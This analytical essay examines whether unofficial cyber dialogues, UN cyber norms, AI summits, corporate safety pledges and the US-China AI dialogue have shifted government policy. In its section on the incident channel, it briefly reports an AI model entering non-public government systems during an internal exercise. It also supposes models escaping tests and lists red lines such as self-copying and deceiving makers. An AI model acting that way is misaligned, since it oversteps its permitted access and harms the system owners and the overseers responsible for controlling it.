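Each think tank that hosts a dialogue usually chooses its own delegation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing host one US-China series. Western analysts have long linked CICIR to the Ministry of State Security, which American prosecutors accuse of commercial hacking. CICIR also hosts the Sino-European Cyber Dialogue with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS).

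Governments fund much of this dialogue and send officials to take part. Delerue and Yang's *Navigating Sino-European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2023) reports that the Swiss and Dutch foreign ministries and the EU sponsored the European side of a legal working group linked to the Sino-European series. CSIS (2011) reports that the American delegation to the fourth US-China round, in May 2011, included staff from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese side included the foreign ministry, the PLA and the ministries for information technology and public security.

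These officials do not speak for their governments. Participants may later describe what was said but not who said it. Adam Segal, who attended several US-China rounds, writes in CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) that the Chinese participants sometimes disagreed among themselves. The two sides also work through scenarios, each describing how it would respond to a particular cyber attack and what help it would expect from other states.

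The distinction between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is unclear in practice. HCSS called the Sino-European series Track 1.5 in 2019 and Track 2 in 2021, when the guests included many of Europe's cyber ambassadors.

Kavanagh, Carr and Berglund (2021) review a decade of such talks in EU Cyber Direct's *Quiet Conversations* and conclude that the talks often served as bridges to official diplomacy. The talks sometimes contributed to policy and sometimes only built relationships. The review also lists "markers of an effective dialogue", which Kavanagh, Carr and Berglund call one small step towards more careful planning. They want organisers to think hard about whom to invite, who should convene and facilitate, what expertise the subject needs, who pays, and how to design and manage the process.

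Their warnings are more pointed than their claims. They think it would be "disingenuous" to start a dialogue without asking which national and personal interests drive it, how others might exploit it, and what official talks have already settled. By 2021 it had become harder to meet counterparts from some countries, sometimes for valid security reasons but just as often without them. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project, itself helps run talks with China, so these warnings are more credible than its praise.

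### From the room to a ministry

A point raised in unofficial talks can reach a government when an official who hears it writes it up for colleagues, or when the hosts put it in a joint statement. Sometimes the same person takes part in both unofficial and official talks. James Lewis of CSIS led the talks with China and was also rapporteur, the member who drafts the report, for the UN expert groups of 2010 and 2013, according to a biography from USCC (2014), the commission that advises the US Congress on China.

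Lewis's two roles meant that ideas could pass between the dialogue and the UN, but the direction is unknown. Lewis could have brought Chinese arguments from the dialogue to the UN or taken UN drafts to the dialogue. A government that cares about a subject will also send its specialists to both, so the same people would appear in both even if the unofficial talks added nothing.

Whichever route it takes, the idea needs support inside the government. The security researcher Dave Aitel argued in 2017 that the real obstacle to limits on hacking is that "every government disagrees internally". A diplomat persuaded by the talks must still win over the armed forces and the intelligence services, which may value hacking. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a study by the American research institute RAND, concludes that unofficial groups can develop ideas, especially on technical matters such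 as verification, but that the ideas must return to official Track 1 talks to have a lasting effect.

### The US-China talks

According to RAND, the CSIS-CICIR series began in 2009, when China suggested unofficial talks to counter American complaints about hacking. The first round took place in Washington that December, and there had been nine by February 2015. RAND judged the talks "marked more by continuity than change", since both sides were mostly still stating their original positions.

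Some Chinese suspicions did fade. Chinese participants at first thought that Cyber Storm, a series of American exercises in responding to cyberattacks, was preparation for surviving a cyberwar that the United States would start. They later dropped the idea. The talks are partly meant to correct such mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell whether the talks corrected this one.

Commercial espionage is a harder test. Over the nine rounds, the Chinese participants understood the American complaint but would not say whether such spying was legitimate. More than five years of explanation did not get Beijing to accept the American distinction between commercial and security spying, but a few weeks of sanctions threats apparently did. The talks may still have helped Beijing understand exactly what Washington wanted it to promise. When RAND's researchers explained the American position to officials and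 experts in Beijing in 2015, most did not dispute it and a couple seemed to agree.

The hosts, CSIS and CICIR, made the strongest claim for the series. After six meetings, they declared in a joint statement, quoted in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, that their agreements had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". Segal, who attended the June 2012 round, gave a more cautious account in *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, describing high mistrust and little clarity about what the two governments could do. Participants were unsure how many hotlines the two countries had. There were at least two, and the Americans thought neither worked.

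The official US-China working group on cyber issues, which the governments set up in 2013, is the best candidate for a result of the CSIS talks. An article on the website China-US Focus lists the talks among the informal dialogues that preceded the group, but it also lists almost a decade of UN discussions and a 2011 agreement between the two presidents that the subject mattered. Mandiant's February 2013 report on PLA hacking had also made the subject urgent.

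China suspended the working group over the American indictments of May 2014. The unofficial dialogue had also stopped, just when such a channel should be most useful. Its eighth round was in May 2013 and its ninth was 21 months later. RAND attributes the gap to the start and end of the official talks. This suggests that the dialogue partly depends on the official relationship it is supposed to replace, although Segal has argued that it would become even more important if official contact ended.

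At the tenth round, in January 2017, Chinese participants told the Americans that an official e-mail channel between the two governments had handled more than 2,000 incidents, mostly networks of hijacked computers, counterfeit sites and website flaws. People had mocked the governments for taking almost nine months to set up the address. The figure came only from the Chinese side. The channel itself came out of official talks, and the dialogue's contribution was to let outsiders hear about it. The channel is still a good example of rivals continuing to cooperate against common criminals.

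*An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal 2017) describes the November round, the first under President Trump. The Chinese side would not discuss military cyber operations. When Americans asked about articles by Chinese defence analysts, the Chinese side replied that researchers should read only official documents, which did not cover the question. The Americans mildly warned about "backsliding" on the 2015 espionage promise, and Segal heard no reply.

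The third subject was the UN, where a group of government experts had failed to agree on a report that June. Chinese speakers suggested several ways forward, including another expert group and a new forum open to more countries. Segal expected Washington to prefer another expert group and thought an open forum would be unworkable, because the last group had failed after growing from 20 members to 25. Just over a year later the General Assembly approved both a Russian proposal for an open forum and a US proposal for another expert group.

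That round therefore gave the Americans an accurate preview of what China would support. It did not bring the two countries' positions closer, and the ideas were not new, since Lewis discussed much the same options that year in CSIS's *Sustaining Progress in International Negotiations on Cybersecurity*. Segal's doubt about the open forum proved wrong, because all UN members accepted its report in March 2021.

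### The Sino-European dialogue

The European series includes more governments and focuses more narrowly on the UN's agenda. At the sixth round, in Hangzhou in November 2016, 36 people from China and nine European countries discussed international law, norms, confidence-building measures and how to govern the internet. The seventh, in Geneva in April 2018, had 43 participants and the eighth, in Beijing in September 2019, had 42, according to HCSS's *8th Sino-European Cyber Dialogue*. More than 50 people took part in the ninth, in Berlin and online in October 2021.

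All the published claims about results come from HCSS, one of the hosts, and are modest. The HCSS note on Hangzhou reports agreement that significant interference in another state's internal affairs is unacceptable, a principle the UN Charter had implied for seventy years. Delegates also welcomed the end of the US government's supervision of the internet's address system. In Berlin they discussed how to "advance the consensus" at the UN, according to HCSS's *Ninth Sino-European Cyber Dialogue*, which mentions no specific proposal.

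The notes also reuse text. The Hangzhou and Geneva notes end with the same sentence about the value of open dialogue. One stated goal of the Geneva meeting was to increase the transparency of "both countries' authorities", although nine European governments and the EU attended. That wording almost exactly matches the CSIS-CICIR statement of several years earlier. Hosts have reason to reuse text that nobody objected to last time, but the reuse means readers cannot tell from these notes whether anyone's position changed.

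The linked working group on international law has published much more. Its task is to study legal questions between meetings of the official EU-China Cyber Task Force and the Sino-European dialogue, so that both can use the results. More than twenty Chinese and European lawyers met in Geneva and online in June 2022, and Delerue and Yang reported where the lawyers agreed in each session.

The two sides agreed on most of the sovereignty questions they discussed. Both also thought that a hacking operation's purpose does not affect whether it breaks international law. That view is hard to reconcile with the American distinction behind the G20 clause, which depends entirely on purpose. Both wanted a clearer procedure for establishing who was behind an attack, but some participants doubted that the major powers would accept a binding one.

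The participants disagreed about whether a state has a legal duty to stop attacks launched from its territory. Several Chinese lawyers said they were wary of this duty because Western states seemed to use it as a substitute for proving who was responsible. The widest gap was over the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians in war. The Europeans assumed that its rules apply to cyber operations and wanted to discuss how. The Chinese participants thought the rules belonged to an age of mechanised warfare and that states should follow their spirit instead.

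This is the most useful document from either series because it records disagreement as carefully as agreement. Comparing a later report with it could show whether the gap has narrowed. The group was still meeting in October 2025, in Suzhou, and had added hidden code placed in foreign networks to its topics, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*.

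### Twelve years at the United Nations

The hosts say that their talks support the UN negotiations, so the UN record is the natural place to look for an effect.

| Year | Result at the UN | Unofficial talks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Fifteen states agree that international law applies to cyberspace | Eighth US-China round, one month earlier |
| 2015 | Twenty states agree on the eleven norms | Ninth US-China round, four months earlier |
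| 2017 | Twenty-five states fail to agree | Tenth US-China round, five months earlier, and the Hangzhou meeting, seven months earlier |
| 2021 | An open working group and a new expert group both agree on reports | Sino-European meeting in Beijing, 2019 |
| 2025 | A second open working group agrees to create a permanent forum | Sino-European meeting in Berlin, 2021, and the legal working group from 2022 |

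The 2013 result seems to be the best evidence that the talks influenced official policy. China had opposed the idea that existing international law covers cyberspace, but Arms Control Today reported that an agreement between China and the United States made the UN group's consensus possible. The CSIS talks had covered the subject for over three years, and Lewis was the UN group's rapporteur. However, the UN report affirmed that "international law, and in particular, the United Nations Charter" applies, according to CFR's *Cyberspace Cannot Live Without Sovereignty, Says Lu Wei*, but did not mention the law of armed conflict, which American officials said the agreement covered. Nine years later, Chinese lawyers in Geneva still opposed applying that law to cyberspace.

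The talks continued in 2017, but the UN group failed. According to The Cipher Brief, its members could not agree on international law, the right to self-defence and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to a wrong). Russia and China feared that the United States would use all three to justify retaliation. The delegates in Hangzhou had spent much of their time on how international law applies, so the failure was not due to a lack of discussion.

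Because unofficial talks preceded every result in the table, they cannot explain why some negotiations succeeded and one failed. They might still have been necessary for the successes, but the only UN negotiation held without them was the first expert group, which met in 2004 and 2005 and ended without agreement. The second group succeeded in 2010, a few months after CSIS and CICIR first met. That timing is consistent with the talks having been necessary, but the Obama administration, which took office in 2009, was also readier than its predecessor to negotiate at the UN.

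The subject under negotiation explains the pattern better. States agreed when the text stated general principles, listed voluntary norms or set up more talks, and failed to agree when it addressed who may retaliate. The 2021 reports mostly reaffirmed and explained the 2015 norms. The 2025 decision created the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent and open forum for discussion among states. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July, where delegates covered threats, norms, law, confidence-building and training, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

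China Radio International reported that China presented a paper at the July meeting adding "digital sovereignty" to its older principle of cyber sovereignty. RAND had found that China's emphasis on sovereignty did not change over the first nine rounds with CSIS. After seventeen years of unofficial talks, China's official claim to sovereignty has become broader.

### Are the norms too obvious to matter?

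Even if the talks had helped to produce the norms, the norms might not be worth much. Devanny (2025) argues this in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace just after the UN agreed on the Global Mechanism. The paper says the eleven norms "read like a list of perfunctory, self-evident truths". The three that forbid something have fared worst. Criminals still operate from states that promised to stop them, and states probably place hidden code in other countries' infrastructure more often than they did in 2015. Nobody can hold a state to account for breaking the norms, and public accusations have not deterred the accused.

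Devanny thinks the real achievement of cyber diplomacy is training and equipping poorer countries, and warns that the United States and Britain are cutting funding for it. He expects more from regional and small-group cooperation than from the UN, and wants states to put more pressure on those that tolerate hackers.

Lewis's 2017 paper contains a reply to part of this. Norms that build on existing law and practice are the easiest for states to follow, so a familiar norm may be a well-chosen one. The norms also gave governments something to work from, as when ASEAN turned them into a checklist. Even the statement that international law applies in cyberspace, which looks obvious now, had to be negotiated because China resisted it before 2013. Most governments have still not explained how they think it applies. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava,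 2026) reports that only 37 states, about a fifth of UN members, had published a position by October 2026.

The reply works for the eight norms that ask states to cooperate, but badly for the three prohibitions, where the problem is getting states to hold back, however obvious the norm. Lewis and Devanny are closer here than they first appear, since Lewis also thinks that states keep norms because of power, or the threat of it. There might have been even more hidden code without the norm, but nobody has been able to make the comparison that would show this.

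### What confidentiality hides

The rule against attributing remarks lets officials speak freely, but it also stops outsiders from tracing what they said, so real effects on policy can go unrecorded. If a phrase from a dialogue appears in a government paper a year later, nobody is allowed to say who proposed it, and the official who wrote the paper will probably not credit a rival state's think tank.

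Public accounts of these talks are more likely to exaggerate their effects than to understate them. Hosts need money for the next meeting, sponsors need to justify providing it, and the participants who could contradict a favourable press release have promised not to quote each other. People who found the talks pointless tend to stop attending rather than write about them. This also applies to the unofficial China-US dialogue on AI, which held its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS, its Chinese organiser at Tsinghua University.

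In *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy* (Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis, 2026), Lewis warns diplomats that companies and civil society groups announce many initiatives with "no real effect on the actions of states". He still values these groups for developing ideas and building support. His warning is useful evidence because he has reason to defend unofficial diplomacy.

He also describes an incident that suggests a more modest use for the talks. In the UN negotiations of 2013, some Western governments sent technical experts with little diplomatic experience, and the Russian negotiator got them to contradict their own countries' positions. Kavanagh and colleagues likewise recall that few governments then had diplomats who understood the subject. A dialogue can give experts and diplomats practice before a mistake matters, whether or not it changes policy.

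Hosts could measure part of the talks' effect without breaking confidentiality. Before each round, they could ask both delegations to predict how the other side would answer ten questions about a scenario, then repeat the exercise with new questions at the end. If the Americans guessed five answers correctly before the meeting and eight after it, the talks would have reduced misperception, which is the hosts' stated aim. The hosts could publish only the two scores. A delegation might give misleading answers, and better guesses would not show that policy had changed, but the scores would be better evidence than press releases. To find effects on policy, the hosts could seal a full record for fifteen years and then let historians compare it with the governments' own papers.

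## What AI summits, company pledges and US-China talks have changed

Since late 2023, governments have tried most kinds of informal diplomacy on frontier AI, including summits, company pledges, links between their testing institutes and talks between Washington and Beijing. Scientists from the two countries have also met in private. Nearly all of this followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which alarmed governments whether or not they later joined any forum. The release, rather than the dialogues, could therefore explain almost every change since.

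### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Their examples were models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or that could escape human oversight by copying themselves. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign.

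The Paris summit of February 2025 adopted no thresholds. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that noted the earlier voluntary commitments and gave more space to access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided hard questions about national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

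India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and about ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. The United States signed this time, but its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | On severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Warned of "catastrophic" harm |
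| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Promised to work on thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | Noted earlier pledges, set no thresholds |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 | Signed | Signed | Supported "secure" and "trustworthy" AI and voluntary measures by industry |

The number of signatories roughly tripled, while the warning about catastrophe disappeared. A text that ninety governments can accept will usually be vaguer than one for thirty, but the number of signatories can't be the whole reason, because the United States and China had both signed the strongest version. The host's interests and the change of government in Washington probably mattered more, as they did in the G20.

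There is little sign that the declarations changed national policy. President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before Bletchley opened, and Britain had already announced its AI Safety Institute. The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley to survey the evidence, is a more likely example of influence. About a hundred experts worked on it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and new editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. In May 2026 the Chinese institute CICIR, which has long hosted unofficial cyber talks, cited the report in an essay arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, summarises the essay. Such a citation can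 show a forum's influence, although a think tank's essay is not government policy.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four joined later. The twenty include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the Chinese firms Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do as a model came close to the limit. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

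A company must write a document to keep the first part of this promise, but the last part is harder because a company that stops loses ground to competitors that carry on.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to a list kept by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Ten of them had signed at the Seoul summit and two, Magic and NVIDIA, had joined later, so 60 per cent of the twenty signatories had kept their promise, at least on paper. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the summit, so at most nine frameworks can be credited to the commitments. Most of the nine appeared within a few weeks of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. It is less clear whether the commitments influenced Google's framework, because its staff knew what the company was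 about to sign.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not help much in judging the pledge's effect. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, all leading Chinese developers, did not sign and are not on METR's list. But none of the three Chinese signatories is on it either, so nationality explains the non-signatories' absence at least as well as not signing does. Almost every leading American developer signed, so there are hardly any American non-signatories to compare them with.

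Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar provision. Legislators seem to have built on what the companies were already doing. Now that the law is in effect, a published framework is only weak evidence that the voluntary pledge still has any force.

The published frameworks also fall well short of risk management standards in industries where accidents can kill people. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues from the French organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from those industries. The criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who inside the company is responsible. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied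 the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

These criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score 35 per cent without having broken its promise. The grades also assess what companies wrote, and a firm could do more or less than its framework describes. The gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in nearly every framework are more informative than the scores. The frameworks did not put a number on the risk the company would tolerate or include a systematic way of looking for unknown risks. They also did not define the capabilities at which the company would pause development, so nobody can tell when it ought to stop.

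*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, covers an earlier set of promises that companies made in 2023. It scores sixteen companies on eight commitments, using what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies got zero. Some of them may protect their weights well without describing how, so the scores are a better guide to openness than to security.

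### The promise to stop

Outsiders cannot know how often a company has held back a model because of its framework. A company can cancel a model before anyone outside hears of it, or release one that its own staff thought should wait. The evidence of how companies have behaved consists mostly of missed deadlines and revised documents.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework on the day the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months. The final version took six months, and in the meantime xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

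OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, adding that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. The new version dropped the promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that the world would be no safer if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

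Both companies were describing the restraint game, and the Seoul text does not change its payoffs. The commitments include no inspections, and a company that breaks them risks only criticism.

Those who believe in socialisation can answer that the companies at least felt obliged to explain themselves, as the United States did when it kept its land mines in South Korea. Anthropic could have quietly ignored its old promise, but it changed the text in public, where critics could attack it. This is useful to other developers because they now know they can no longer count on the promise. But Anthropic made the change when the promise was starting to look burdensome, which is when a norm is supposed to affect behaviour.

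### What the safety institutes have made together

A group of governments also agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and in November 2024 their AI safety institutes launched a network in San Francisco. China was not among the first members, which were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The network's main joint product is a series of three testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the result. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud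 and cyber attacks. Testers had to read the steps an agent took as well as its final answer, because an agent can do something dangerous before reaching a harmless result.

The conditional view expects informal bodies to do this kind of coordination work well. If Japan and Britain get different results for the same model because they phrased a question differently, both gain from agreeing on a method. The network also passes the check on timing better than the summit declarations do, because it came after the Seoul statement. Comparing it with outsiders is simple, since no other group of governments had anything like it. But Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to test models together, so part of this would have happened anyway.

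The network's members have not agreed to accept each other's test results or to delay the release of a model that fails. They have also stopped calling the work "safety". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members kept testing under the new name, so dropping the word did less damage here than in the G20's texts, which had no staff to continue the work.

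### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

China is not in the network, so its direct talks with the United States are the main channel between the two leading AI powers. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The two governments issued no joint text and set no date for another meeting.

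On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina attributes this to the Geneva talks. The timing fits for China but not for the United States, which had already made the commitment in 2022, together with Britain and France. In May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Only China's position therefore changed. Russia, which had no comparable talks with Washington, had not made the commitment.

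It was also an easy change to make, because no leader is eager to hand a decision of that size to a machine and neither government has to let the other inspect its command system. The statement does rule out a system that retaliates automatically if the leaders are dead, which a frightened government might want. The Soviet Union built a system partly along those lines. Other causes also contributed, since Biden had two months left in office and Xi had good reason to calm relations before Donald Trump returned.

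Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for almost two years. After Trump's visit to Beijing on 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Semafor reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the aim was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Both governments would gain from that, because neither wants a terrorist group to have a model that can help build a weapon. But an agreement to keep models from nonstate actors would be awkward for China, whose companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download.

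Semafor reported that some people in Washington thought a dialogue could backfire, and that even supporters were wary of trusting China. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can want talks for that reason without expecting either side to change its position.

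Bessent had expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the first session had taken place during the eighth round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He gave no details of the discussion.

### One agreement with two names

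Xi made a state visit to Washington that same week. Afterwards both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents, but published no joint text. The wording below comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and from the White House statement as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

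| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use his term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. Either the Americans overstated what Xi had accepted or Chinese officials ignored it, and in both cases the two governments' statements did not converge on a name for the technology.

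The difference is harmless as long as officials treat the two terms as synonyms, but it could matter if they ever write rules for the channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. An official who read the American text that way could argue that no incident so far has involved super intelligence, so there has been nothing to report.

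The two governments also presented the deal differently. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked whether China had moved towards the American approach, which favours narrow arrangements on safety and warnings between particular countries. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Washington has shown little interest in the UN route, so bilateral talks are one of the few forms of cooperation both will accept.

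Several causes could explain why the agreement came in September. The presidents had promised a dialogue in May, so the timing fits a process already under way. Public alarm may also have helped. Earlier in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and several heads of AI companies had called for stricter regulation. Trump first dismissed such fears as a "sick conspiracy", and Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering, but both governments then softened their tone. The governments may also have wanted something to announce at a summit that, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, produced no major breakthroughs. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

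### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also expected each side to be able to alert the other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story published by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had announced a date for the exchange, who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

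Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xi asked for coordination without proposing any rule that would bind China.

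It is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place, and the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the only exchange. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's remarks on AI but does not mention a session of the dialogue or the channel. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next exchange as set for that month and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. If officials did meet, they have not published any decision on thresholds or staffing.

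Bessent did announce one result after returning to Washington, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all armed force, which is a large step. But Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of "major" operations. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first version and probably comply with the second. Xinhua reported only the general point about human control, so no Chinese text shows which version Xi accepted, if either.

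The channel's value depends more on its undecided details than on its announcement. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Washington would have had good reason to call Beijing before it mistook the intrusion for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

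Even with agreed criteria, the recipient would have to decide whether to believe the call. Suppose China traces a hundred intrusions a year to American networks, and two of them were caused by models that escaped from a test. If the United States reports both but also passes off five deliberate operations as accidents, China receives seven reports, of which only two are true, so it would be foolish to relax on hearing one. China could use the model's logs to tell the true reports from the false, but the logs might also reveal how the model works and which software flaws it found. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, which is realistic but would not solve this problem.

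Governments also may not answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Nobody has published a case of suspected adversaries using the cyber contact lists.

### Did the unofficial talks come first?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The first meeting was held at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its makers. Two months later, ministers in Seoul named several of the same dangers.

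The ideas were older than the meeting, so the order of events is weak evidence of its influence. In their 2023 frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI had both written about models that could replicate themselves or help make weapons. Scientists, companies and officials were reading the same research, and some people belonged to more than one of these groups. The red lines have not become policy, and the scientists were still asking governments to adopt them at later meetings in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025.

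China's official position on human control came at least as early. In October 2023 its government published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI that "always remains under human control". Xinhua reported Xi's remarks in Shenzhen three years later in almost the same words. The American promise on nuclear weapons dated from 2022. An unofficial dialogue on AI and security between Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University had begun a few years earlier. It may have helped to prepare Chinese officials for the Lima statement, but there is no public record of what they took from it.

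The incident channel is the best evidence for the influence of unofficial dialogue. On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents and technical exchanges on testing. She thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and favoured work on narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlapped. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also recommended incident reporting and early warning, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into testing or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. aisafetychina collected both articles at the time, and the governments announced a channel in September.

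This sequence may reflect the experts' influence, and it fits the expectation that officials take up experts' technical proposals more readily than proposals to give something up. But hotlines are an old way to prevent misunderstanding. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, so American officials could easily have thought of it without a Chinese professor's suggestion. Xiao and Cai also published during preparations for a summit where AI was widely expected to come up, so they may have known what their government was ready to accept.

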